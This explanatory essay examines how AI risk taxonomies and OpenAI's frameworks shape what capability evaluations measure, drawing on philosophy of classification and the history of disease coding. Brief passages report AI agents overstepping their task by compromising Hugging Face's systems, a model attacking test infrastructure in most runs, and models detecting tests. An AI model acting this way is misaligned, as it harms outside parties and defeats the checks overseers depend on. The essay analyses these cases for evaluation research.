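# How AI risk and capability taxonomies shape what evaluations measure

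## How a taxonomy becomes a set of tests

A taxonomy is a set of categories together with rules for assigning things to them. AI developers, regulators and researchers use taxonomies of risks and capabilities to decide what to test in an AI system and what to do about the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles the most serious dangers, has three main categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI has committed to measuring all three whenever it deploys a model that the framework covers, and it may test for other things as well.

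A taxonomy's axis is the property by which it divides things. Five axes recur in writing about AI. Modality is the kind of data a system takes in or produces, such as text, images or sound. Architecture is how the system is built, for instance as a large language model. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing each step. Application is what people use it for, such as medicine or hiring. Cause is what leads to a harm, such as a malicious user, an accident, or a model doing something nobody asked for.

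Suppose a fraudster clones a customer's voice and talks a bank clerk into a transfer. The case belongs under audio if a taxonomy sorts by modality, under banking if it sorts by application, and under malicious use if it sorts by cause. A team working from a list of modalities will probably test how well the system imitates voices, while a team working from a list of causes is more likely to test whether the system refuses to help criminals.

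Many taxonomies include a residual category, such as "other" or "unspecified", for anything that doesn't fit the named ones. OpenAI's taxonomy has no such category. It has three main categories and five "research categories", which include nuclear threats and long-range autonomy, and each has a name and a definition.

### Hazards, capabilities and evaluations

A hazard is a possible source of harm, whether or not harm has occurred. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a review of the measures that computing researchers have proposed for AI ethics, uses a stricter definition from safety engineering. Under this definition, a hazard exists when an observable property of a system moves outside its expected range, and a "criterion" marks where the range ends. For example, a lending model that approves one group far less often than another is a hazard, while the harm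 is what happens to the person who cannot get a loan.

A capability is what a model can do when directed to, and a propensity is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. For example, a model may be able to write malicious software but never do so unasked. The two call for different tests. According to *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), testers look for a capability by pushing the model to its limit with extra tools and training, and for a propensity by watching what it does by default.

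An evaluation is any structured test of a risk or a capability. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so it is easy to repeat and to compare across models. In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and look for weaknesses. In a controlled trial, one group of people attempts a task with an AI model and another attempts it with, for example, only web search. The difference between the groups' results shows how much the model helps.

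A test produces a score that is meant to measure some quality, called the construct. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators sometimes confuse the construct with the formula they use to quantify it. Evaluators who do this can no longer ask whether the formula was a good choice.

### One category from name to decision

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into computer systems. OpenAI has published enough about this category for readers to trace it from its name to a decision about GPT-6 Astra, a model the company released in September 2026.

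Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The outcome must also be new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, the capability must be measurable, so the categories and the available tests help determine each other. A danger that nobody yet knows how to test can become a research category at most.

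The next step is to define each category in writing. OpenAI defines cybersecurity as a model's ability to help develop tools and carry out operations for both defence and attack. In May 2026 it announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* calls the corresponding category "Cyber offense" and defines it in terms of the risk of enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for example by lowering the barriers to entry for attackers. Testers can measure the ability in the first definition by giving the model tasks to do on its own, but to find out whether a model lowers barriers to entry, they would need a controlled trial with inexperienced people.

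The definition is still too broad to test, so what the tests measure comes from the wording of the capability thresholds, the levels at which the company requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's maintainers do not yet know about) of every severity, in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The second is to devise and execute a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A test that follows this wording closely needs unknown flaws and well-defended targets, and the model must work without human help.

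Their test items met these demands to very different degrees. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of how it tested the model, lists four public benchmarks, two internal ones, and assessments by its own experts and by Irregular, an outside security firm. One of the public benchmarks, ExploitBench, has 41 items, each a known flaw in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. For each item, the model receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. Another public benchmark, SRE-Bench, tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, a skill that is useful to an attacker but is not itself an attack. The expert-led assessments matched the threshold much more closely. Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, and the supervising experts were not allowed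 to contribute ideas.

These items had also changed while the category kept its name, so comparing "cybersecurity" results across two years means comparing different tests. OpenAI used to rely on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into a prepared system to recover a hidden string. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), scores on one such exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for a successor that November. By the time of Astra, the company had retired its internal exercises because models did too well on them for the scores to be informative.

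The category's wording has little influence on scoring, because each benchmark's builders set the rules. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each flaw, counting 16 intermediate achievements pooled over five attempts. ExploitGym, another of the four public benchmarks, gives credit only for running code on the target through the intended flaw. A model that got halfway on every item would score 50% under ExploitBench's rule and zero under ExploitGym's. OpenAI reports that Astra failed to exploit the flaw in one ExploitBench task, then recalled a different published flaw and broke in through that. ExploitGym's rule would have marked the attempt as a failure. Astra's total on ExploitBench was 100%, which OpenAI thinks may be inflated.

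Someone then has to compare the scores with the threshold. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. The phrasing reflects a general limit of testing that Grey and Segerie point out, which is that an evaluation can confirm that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. The best evidence came from expert-led assessments, in which Astra broke into a browser build after 29 hours. When the experts found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

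Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 hardest real-world challenges, against 34 for the previous model, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. If the threshold had included the word "fully", that finding would have weighed heavily against a Critical verdict. The company's own experts also described success against two systems, and it seems fair to ask whether two counts as "many".

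The framework's wording mattered again when OpenAI decided how to proceed. The framework calls for the company to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls, which the word "until" can be read to allow. It then released the model, at first limiting the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also revising the framework.

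### Three ways a hazard goes unmeasured

The simplest way for a hazard to go untested is for no category to name it. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Neither the main categories nor the research categories of the 2025 framework mention them. Researchers can still test for manipulation, but the framework doesn't assign anyone at the company to do so before a release.

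A hazard can also span several categories without any test covering all of it. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The skill involved falls under cybersecurity, acting at length without direction falls under long-range autonomy (one of the research categories), and going beyond the assigned task is a propensity. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of the combination, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, tried this in 56% of runs when the usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Astra's result is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, a limitation OpenAI acknowledges for its alignment evaluations.

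Scores on individual tasks are a poor guide to how a model will perform on a whole attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives results for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model passed 71.4% of separate expert-level tasks. The institute also tested it on a full simulated break-in of 32 steps, which it completed in 2 of 10 attempts. If each step had been an independent task with a 71.4% chance of success, the model would have completed the break-in about twice in 100,000 attempts.

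Finally, a category may contain tests that are easier to build, run or mark but measure something else. ExploitBench, for example, measures the exploitation of known flaws, while the threshold concerns unknown ones. The expert-led assessments made up for that mismatch, but the problem is harder to solve in biology. The Critical threshold there concerns novel threats on the scale of the most dangerous pathogens, and nobody can safely ask a model to produce one and then check the result in a laboratory. One of the four tests in use asks the model to predict mutations in viruses that infect bacteria, a task that OpenAI describes as "not directly threat relevant". Astra scored below the threshold on all four. OpenAI concluded that the model was not Critical in biology, but that conclusion depends on how closely these tests track the real danger.

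Each of these gaps needs a different repair: a new category, a joint test, or better items in an existing category. Evaluators often report coverage, the share of a taxonomy's categories that have relevant tests. Even a simple count can show that a field is lopsided. Rismani and colleagues, for example, found that about 90% of 791 measures fell under four of eleven ethical principles. But coverage doesn't show which hazards the taxonomy leaves out, and evaluators have to read a test's items to find out whether it is mislabelled.

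### Comparing taxonomies and the people who apply them

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. A crosswalk for OpenAI's two documents would put "Cybersecurity" and "Cyber offense" in the same row, although the first includes defence and the second does not. An attack by an unsupervised agent would fall under one category in one document and perhaps two in the other. Crosswalks are convenient but risky, because a filled row can look like an exact match when the categories only overlap.

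Another difficulty is that two people may apply the same taxonomy differently. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two people sort 100 incident reports into "cyber" and "other":

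| | Second person: cyber | Second person: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: cyber | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First person: other | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 reports, so pₒ is 0.70. By chance, both would choose "cyber" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of cases and "other" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, well below the raw agreement of 0.70.

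Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. Suppose two people label 100 reports. They agree that 2 are "cyber" and 88 are "other", and each labels 5 more as "cyber" that the other does not. They agree 90% of the time, but kappa is only about 0.23. A high kappa shows that people apply the categories consistently, which they could do even with a bad taxonomy.

### Kinds of evidence

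Whether the choice of axis changes what evaluators test and miss is largely an empirical question. Several kinds of evidence are relevant, each suited to a different question.

- Philosophical argument: do good categories follow divisions that already exist in the world, or do people make them to serve a purpose?
- The history of disease classification: why do the keepers of a long-lived taxonomy revise it, and how far does the comparison with AI hold?
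- Disease statistics from before and after a revision: how much can the recorded numbers move when only the categories change?
- Experiments in which people receive different category lists: does the list affect what they notice and how they judge it?
- Comparison of published AI taxonomies: which hazards does each axis group together, and which does it separate?
- Audits of benchmarks: which categories have many tests, and which have few or none?
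- Company frameworks before and after revision: when a category appears or disappears, do the tests change with it?
- Correlations between test scores: do tests in the same category rise and fall together, as they should if they measure one thing?
- Incident records: what harms have occurred that the categories did not anticipate?

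## Philosophical arguments about whether categories are found or made

Philosophers disagree about whether good categories follow divisions that already exist in the world or whether people draw them to suit a purpose. If the divisions already exist, one list of AI risks is right, and evaluators can find the gaps in theirs by studying AI systems more closely. If people draw the categories to suit a purpose, two careful teams may end up with different lists, and each will have to explain what its list is for.

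### Five views of what holds a category together

A natural kind is a group whose members belong together whether or not anyone has grouped them. Some philosophers think there are no such groups, and others think they exist and have essences. Positions in between are more popular, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*.

Essentialists such as Brian Ellis hold that every natural kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that all its members have and nothing else does. All zinc atoms, and no others, have 30 protons, for example. Hugh Mellor objected that essentialists simply assume that essences exist, according to the 2011 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Another difficulty is that if every natural kind must have an essence, many biological species do not qualify, and some philosophers would say the same of many chemical elements,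 according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds*. It is hard to see what property could define a category like offensive cyber capability the way proton number defines zinc.

Richard Boyd dropped the requirement that all members of a kind share any one property. He described kinds as homeostatic property clusters, in which some mechanism makes several properties tend to occur together and the edges of the group can be fuzzy. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) gives biological species as the main example. Tigers resemble one another because they interbreed and share ancestors. A tiger without stripes is therefore still a tiger, and a zoologist who sees a few tiger traits in an animal has good reason to expect the rest. On this view, cyber capability would be a real kind if something about the way models learn made cyber skills rise and fall together. Whether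 that happens is partly a statistical question.

In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré defends promiscuous realism, the view that there are many real divisions, that they cut across each other, and that no single set is the correct one. For example, botanists used to put garlic and onions in the lily family. Cooks distinguish them from lilies by taste, and that difference is as real as anything botanists noticed. By the same reasoning, a taxonomy of AI risks by modality and another by cause could both be right.

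The psychologist Peter Zachar argues that psychiatric categories are practical kinds. Clinicians keep a diagnosis because it is useful for tasks such as choosing a treatment or predicting the course of an illness, and a diagnosis that works well for one task may work badly for another.

Ian Hacking studied categories that change the people they classify. People who learn how doctors or officials have classified them may start to behave differently, until the description no longer fits and the experts have to revise it. Hacking called such categories interactive kinds and contrasted them with indifferent kinds such as quarks, which behave the same whatever physicists call them. AI capabilities don't fit neatly into either group. A developer who knows that regulators test for a skill can train a model to show more or less of it, so the category can change what it describes even if the model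 has no information about it. A model that detects a test and adjusts its behaviour would be closer to Hacking's human examples.

### The argument that no taxonomy is neutral

Nelson Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, which first appeared in 1970, is an attack on the idea that likeness explains why people group things as they do. Goodman was not writing about taxonomies in particular, but the paper supplies most of an argument that none of them can be neutral:

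1. To put two things in the same category is to treat them as alike in some respect.
2. Any two things are alike in indefinitely many respects and different in indefinitely many others.
3. Likeness alone therefore cannot settle which things belong together. Somebody has to choose the respects that count, or give some of them more weight.
4. Which respects count depends on what the person doing the sorting wants to achieve.
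5. People want to achieve different things, so a taxonomy that suits one purpose will suit some other purpose less well.

It follows that no taxonomy is neutral between purposes. Goodman supports the claim about indefinitely many respects with a count. Suppose a property is a class, meaning any collection of things, and the world contains n things. Any two things then share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, because each of the other n − 2 things can be either included in or left out of a class that contains both. For example, if the world contained only four AI incidents (a bank fraud with a cloned voice, a phishing email to a bank, a parody of a singer's voice, and an agent that deletes a database), any two would share exactly four properties. The fraud would therefore have as much in common with the database deletion as with the phishing email.

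This result depends on accepting every arbitrary collection as a property, including "being either the fraud or the deleted database", which few people would call a resemblance. Goodman considers counting only important properties, but replies that importance is "a highly volatile matter". At an airport check-in desk, the pilot cares how much the bags weigh, while the passengers care who owns them and where they are going. So the argument depends less on the arithmetic than it seems to, and rests mainly on the observation, which is hard to dispute, that people with different jobs care about different properties.

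The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote a formula for similarity in 1977 that shows where purposes enter. If A and B are the sets of features that someone notices in two things, then

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A \ B) − β f(B \ A)

Here f measures how much a set of features matters to that person, while θ, α and β set the relative weight of shared and unshared features. Suppose the bank fraud has the features audio, banking and deception, the phishing email has text, banking and deception, and the parody has audio and music. If every weight is 1, the fraud scores 0 against the email and −2 against the parody, so it belongs with the email. An evaluator who builds detectors for fake audio might give audio a weight of 5. The fraud then scores −4 against the email and 2 against the parody, so it belongs with the parody.

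Hendrycks and colleagues' test of general intelligence in AI covers ten abilities, each worth 10%. Reynolds argues that giving them equal weight is also a choice. A model with perfect marks in nine abilities and zero for long-term memory storage would score 90%, even though it could retain nothing between sessions. Reynolds proposes weights that draw on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. But the paper's example weights give memory storage only 7%, so the same model would score 93%, making this problem slightly worse. Reynolds also proposes a separate index of durable learning, which would reveal the model's lack of long-term memory.

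### Whether the argument survives the success of prediction

Realists about natural kinds have a good reply. A chemist who measures the melting point of one piece of pure zinc can predict the melting point of every other piece, but nobody can make a comparable prediction about the contents of a kitchen drawer. If people sorted things only by what they wanted, this difference would be a mystery. *Natural Kinds*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sets out the realist explanation that some categories follow similarities and differences that really exist. Philosophers who are not essentialists can also give this explanation. Barberousse, Longy and colleagues (2020) place both Boyd and Dupré among the philosophers who look to explanatory or predictive power.

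Goodman argues that knowing the future will resemble the past gives no guidance about what to expect. Suppose that a few measurements lie on a straight line. Countless curves also pass through those points, so wherever the next measurement falls, it will resemble the earlier ones in lying on some curve with them. This is a serious problem in philosophy, but it counts equally against every prediction, including those that evaluators make when they rely on a test, so it gives no reason to think that one taxonomy is as good as another. Evaluators can compare two taxonomies by using each to predict results that nobody has looked at yet and seeing which does better.

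So a weaker form of the argument holds. Whoever does the sorting chooses what to predict, and facts about the world determine which grouping predicts it best. Sorting incidents by modality is probably better for a team that wants to know which scams a fake-voice detector will stop, while sorting them by application is better for a team that wants to know which businesses will lose money. Neither taxonomy is neutral, but either could turn out to be bad at predicting what it was chosen to predict. Zinc comes close to being a neutral category because so many purposes lead to the same grouping, which predicts density, melting point and how the metal reacts with acid. It is an open question how closely any category of AI risk resembles zinc in this way, and the answer may vary between categories.

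One reason for doubt is that AI systems are artefacts, things that people make. According to *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), philosophers have traditionally denied that artefacts form real kinds, because an artefact's function is independent of its physical make-up. A sundial and a quartz watch both tell the time, but knowing how one goes wrong does not help predict how the other will. The same could be true of two medical AI systems with different architectures. Other philosophers think that some artefacts do form real kinds, if the definition combines function with other features. For AI, that might mean sorting systems by both application and architecture.

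### What disappears into "other"

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of how institutions build and use classifications, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe an ideal system as one that applies consistent principles, has categories that never overlap and covers everything in its domain. They had never seen a working system that met these requirements. For example, a library may follow an official scheme and still keep its bestsellers on a separate shelf and its most expensive books in a locked room. OpenAI's framework doesn't meet the requirements either, because the Hugging Face incident spanned more than one of its categories and mass manipulation fits none of them.

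More broadly, they claim that every category favours one point of view and silences another. Schools that sort students by standardised test scores, for instance, reward some kinds of knowledge and make others invisible. Bowker and Star regard this as unavoidable and not bad in itself, but they call it dangerous because it is an ethical choice that people seldom notice. Goodman's argument shows only that somebody must choose, while Bowker and Star add that the choice puts some people at a disadvantage, and that those people may have had no part in it.

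Cases that fit none of the named categories often go into a residual one. *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) lists ten such categories from official forms and surveys, including "refused to answer", "don't know" and "incoherent". A residual category records how many cases there are but not the reasons for them. A reply might be recorded as incoherent because the respondent has dementia, speaks a different language or is tired of surveys, and an analyst who sees only the total cannot tell these people apart. Star also observes that people mostly use residual categories to get on with their main problem, so they rarely examine what the categories contain.

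A taxonomy's rule for what gets its own category can leave important things without one. When Star was writing, the official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand had 77 categories for jobs "not elsewhere classified", which held occupations with too few people to list separately. Star points out that this rule would put the Prime Minister in one of them. A taxonomy of AI incidents that named only common events would likewise put a rare catastrophe in a leftover category. OpenAI's framework avoids this by choosing categories by severity, but a widespread, moderate harm may then not qualify for one.

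Omitting a residual category, as OpenAI does, does not solve the problem. People can at least see how large an "other" category is, and may ask why if it grows. Without one, a hazard that fits no category may not appear in the results at all.

### What it takes for a model to have a capability

Even with a sensible category, evaluators need to know what it means for a model to have the capability in question. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. A model "tries" in this sense when aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that it has intentions. The model has the capability if, under some set of background conditions, such as a style of prompt, it reliably succeeds when it tries across a range of test questions.

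Reliability matters because a program that chooses words at random will occasionally answer a hard question correctly. The reference to background conditions separates an ability from how well it shows on a given occasion. Someone who can spot a forged vase still has that ability in a badly lit room, and a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether models understand that other people can hold false beliefs. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still show this ability in the probabilities it gives to the possible answers.

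The condition about aiming at the task excludes coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, it will answer "What is 23 + 34?" correctly without adding anything. Harding and Sharadin suggest checking whether a model is adding by changing the input. If it is, the answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the user only rewords the question. They cite the case of BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Its success came largely from three simple rules, such as saying yes whenever the statements had enough words in common. When researchers wrote examples for which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

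The method has limits. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the correct answer, so the evaluator has almost no irrelevant details to vary. And if the evaluator discards most of a model's outputs because they were not real attempts at the task, the few that remain are weak evidence.

Under this definition, a model that refuses to write malware has not shown that it can't, because refusing is not trying. Evaluators have to look for conditions under which the model does try, and they can never check every condition, so tests cannot prove that a capability is absent. The definition also concerns what a model can do by itself. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with the help of a model that cannot create it alone, but they leave such cases for another paper. These are the cases that matter most for OpenAI's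 "Cyber offense" category, because it addresses barriers to entry.

### From tested items to untested ones

Evaluators nearly always want to draw conclusions about more than the items they tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing an appraiser's ability to spot forgeries using only Yuan dynasty vases. A good result is evidence about Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough, which raises Goodman's question of which respects count. Here it matters whether the signs that reveal a Yuan forgery, perhaps something in the glaze, also reveal a Ming one, not that a museum might file both under "Chinese ceramics".

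The inference is safest when the tested items are a random sample of those the evaluator cares about. Suppose the 41 flaws in ExploitBench were a random sample of a large pool of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a model exploited all 41. An evaluator could then say with 95% confidence that the model would fail on no more than about 7% of the pool. If its failure rate were 7%, its chance of a perfect score would be 0.93⁴¹, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make that chance lower. But the calculation supports no conclusion about flaws outside that pool, such as unknown flaws or flaws in other programs, even though these also come under cybersecurity.

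To draw conclusions about items outside the pool, the evaluator needs some reason to think that whatever produced the right answers will also work on those items. The score cannot provide that reason. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model may answer correctly through reasoning, memory or coincidence, and that a single accuracy figure does not show which. GPT-4, for example, had largely memorised one well-known set of questions about cause and effect, so a high score on them would have been poor evidence that it could reason about new cases. Experience with people doesn't help much either. Someone who passes a law exam can usually do some related legal work, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that AI systems' capability profiles differ significantly from humans', and that success depends heavily on the particular examples in the test.

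*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes each item by what it demands on 18 dimensions, estimates a model's ability on the same dimensions, and compares the two profiles to predict whether the model will succeed on a new item. Two items from the same category can therefore lead to opposite predictions if one demands much more than the other. Comparing profiles seems a better basis for prediction than a shared category name, but people still chose the 18 dimensions, and a demand they left out cannot affect the prediction.

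### How AI researchers use these ideas

AI researchers who build taxonomies sometimes raise the same problems, mostly as warnings about their own work. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, caution that taxonomies can direct action towards some issues over others, much as Bowker and Star argued. They built their own taxonomy from a review of 172 articles and frameworks. Their search terms included "allocative harm" (unfair distribution of resources or opportunities) and "representational harm" (demeaning or stereotyped portrayals) because these categories already dominated the field, and both became major categories in the new taxonomy. They explained this choice and also used other search terms and methods, but a harm that nobody had yet named would have been harder for them to find.

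*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes taxonomies as "political projects" and warns that an oversimplified one can mislead people about how severe a harm is. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of harms from speech generators, acknowledges that no such list is likely to be complete. Its categories come from reported incidents, so it does not cover harms that went unreported. Unusually, Reynolds goes beyond a warning and uses Boyd's philosophy to propose a different way of scoring a test.

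None of these arguments can establish how much the choice of categories affects what evaluations measure. Suppose one team sorts risks by modality, another sorts them by cause, and each writes 100 tests. Goodman's reasoning is equally sound whether the two sets share 95 tests or only five, but the choice of axis would hardly matter in the first case and would determine most of what an evaluation programme found in the second. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires comparing the tests that people actually write.

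## How disease classification developed, and its use as a model for AI

Over several centuries, doctors and statisticians have classified diseases by symptom, body part and cause, and have left a record of why they switched from one basis to another. Countries around the world now use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to count deaths by cause and to record why people need treatment. The World Health Organization (WHO) took it over in 1948. Several researchers want to classify AI failures in a similar way.

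### From symptoms to causes

The 17th-century English physician Thomas Sydenham grouped diseases by their symptoms. He classed fevers, for example, as intermittent, remittent or continuous, whatever their cause. Jeong (2026), who proposes a way to classify AI failures in *M-CARE*, objects that grouping by symptoms helps doctors recognise a fever more than treat it. Malaria and an infection of the heart's lining can both cause an intermittent fever, but they need different treatments.

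Later physicians borrowed their methods from botany. According to *History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death* (Moriyama, Loy and Robb-Smith, 2011), François Boissier de Sauvages divided diseases into ten classes, mainly by symptom, and then into about 300 orders. William Farr, who began compiling England's death statistics in 1839, needed a simpler list because a very detailed one would have left too few deaths in each category to draw statistical conclusions about public health. He therefore sorted diseases by how they affect a population. He put epidemic and other communicable diseases in one class, whose total showed how healthy a place was, and sporadic diseases in another, which he subdivided by body part. Violent deaths formed another class, and diseases rare in England had no category of their own.

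Marc d'Espine of Geneva objected that sorting by body part would scatter diseases that attack many organs, such as tuberculosis and syphilis, and hide their total death tolls. An international congress asked him and William Farr to draft a joint list, but they could not agree on how to group the causes of death, and in 1855 each presented his own list. D'Espine grouped causes by their nature, under headings such as "gouty" and "herpetic". The congress adopted a compromise, but most countries went on using their own lists.

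In 1893 Jacques Bertillon, head of statistics for the city of Paris, presented the list that eventually became the ICD. He chose body site as the main axis because headings based on the nature of a disease, such as d'Espine's "gouty" group, tend to lose their meaning over time, while individual diseases stay recognisable. But the list mixed its axes from the beginning, because Bertillon kept all tuberculosis together and subdivided it by site, as d'Espine would have wanted, and did the same with cancer.

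The German pathologist Rudolf Virchow had already argued in 1858 that doctors could understand disease by studying cells. Jeong credits him with starting the move from what a disease looks like to the mechanism behind it. Statisticians followed slowly. In 1927 the committee preparing the fourth revision of Bertillon's list still thought it too early to give causes more weight throughout, and expected to reclassify diseases by cause as doctors learned more. It did adopt one rule that favoured causes: if a disease's name consists of a noun and an adjective, the disease is classified by the adjective. Tuberculous meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, therefore belongs under tuberculosis and not with other kinds of meningitis. In 1938 the next revision moved two late forms of syphilis from the nervous-system section to the one for infections.

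### Why one disease can belong in two chapters

WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) describes the ICD as a "variable-axis" classification, meaning that its parts group conditions by different criteria. The chapter on infections groups them by cause, while the chapter on the respiratory system groups them by body site. Another chapter covers symptoms, abnormal test results and other manifestations that do not belong to any disease listed elsewhere.

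Some diseases therefore fit in two chapters. A stroke damages the brain because a blood vessel bursts or becomes blocked, so it could count as a disease of the nervous system or of the circulation. In 1965 the eighth revision moved strokes from the nervous system chapter to the circulation chapter. In 1989 the tenth revision made the opposite move for transient ischaemic attacks, in which part of the brain briefly loses its blood supply. Such moves can change the number of deaths recorded under a chapter even when nobody's health has changed.

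Statisticians assign each death to a single category so that nobody is counted twice in official death statistics. When a death certificate lists several conditions, they count the one that started the chain of events leading to death. If that condition fits two chapters, the chapters for infections, tumours, pregnancy and injuries take priority over those for body systems. Lung cancer, for example, counts as a tumour, not a respiratory disease. The chapters for pregnancy and for the period around birth take priority over all the others, so an infection that complicates a pregnancy generally goes in the pregnancy chapter.

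These rules keep the counts consistent, but they don't prove that lung cancer is more truly a tumour than a disease of the lungs. WHO acknowledges that a condition's place in the classification depends on international agreement and legacy.

Hospitals often need diseases grouped by organ system instead, because a neurologist who treats meningitis wants to find it among diseases of the nervous system. The ninth revision, in 1975, therefore gave some diagnoses two codes. A dagger marks the code for the underlying disease, and an asterisk marks the code for its manifestation in a particular organ. Experts preparing the tenth revision also tried lists with two full axes but, Moriyama and colleagues report, concluded that these did not improve on the traditional layout. Many users would have been unhappy with any replacement, which weakens this conclusion as support for the traditional layout.

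### "Other specified" and "unspecified"

The ICD has two kinds of residual category. Coders, who turn medical records into codes, use "other specified" when the doctor has named a precise condition that has no category of its own, and "unspecified" when the record is too vague for a more exact code. In ICD-11, the current version, "other specified" codes usually end in Y and "unspecified" codes in Z. WHO illustrates the difference with conditions that are either congenital or acquired. Those two options cover every case, so the list needs no "other" category, but it still needs "unspecified" for patients whose records don't show which kind they have.

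Growth in "other specified" may mean the taxonomy needs a new category, while growth in "unspecified" probably means people need to keep better records. A list of AI incidents with a single "other" category would combine these two problems.

Guessing at the missing detail can be worse. Before the eighth revision, if a doctor recorded an aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery) without further description, coders assumed that syphilis had caused it, so some of the syphilis in the old statistics was only assumed.

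### One diagnosis in ICD-10 and ICD-11

ICD-10 gives tuberculous meningitis two codes, A17.0† in the chapter on infections and G01* in the chapter on the nervous system. Coders must record A17.0 and may add G01. If a patient dies of the disease, national statistics will show a death from tuberculosis. A hospital that wants to know how much meningitis its neurologists treat can count G01, but only if its coders added it. ICD-10 has only about 80 asterisk categories such as G01, so most diagnoses do not have this option.

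ICD-11 separates the collection of diseases from the lists that people use for counting. WHO keeps a shared base, called the Foundation, in which every disease, injury and symptom is an entity with its own identifier. An entity can have several parents, so oesophageal cancer is classed as both a cancer and a condition of the digestive system. WHO draws separate lists from the base for uses such as death statistics, primary care and dermatology. Within each list, a category has only one parent, so no category is counted twice in the totals.

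In this design, tuberculous meningitis is a single entity that the base can connect to both infections and diseases of the nervous system. It appears once in the list for death statistics, under infections because of the priority rule. A researcher counting every disease of the nervous system can still include it by following the other connection, even if the coder didn't record that connection.

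Coders can also combine codes to add detail. A stem code can stand alone, while an extension code adds a detail, such as a body part or an infecting agent, and needs a stem code to go with it. A combination takes one of two forms:

- stem code & extension code
- stem code / stem code

For this patient, an extension code could show that the meningitis was present on admission. A slash could link the meningitis to a second condition, such as a stroke it caused. The identifiers also reduce the information lost in residual categories, because a rare disease keeps its own identifier even when a list counts it under "other specified".

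Farr wrote in 1856 that a physician, a pathologist and a jurist might each classify diseases in the way that best suited their inquiries. ICD-11 comes closer to allowing this than earlier versions did, and an AI taxonomy could copy its structure. The taxonomy's base would hold the bank fraud with a cloned voice as one entry linked to audio, banking and malicious use, and each team would draw the list it needed from the base. The taxonomy would record the Hugging Face incident by combining codes for cyber capability, long-range autonomy and going beyond the assigned task.

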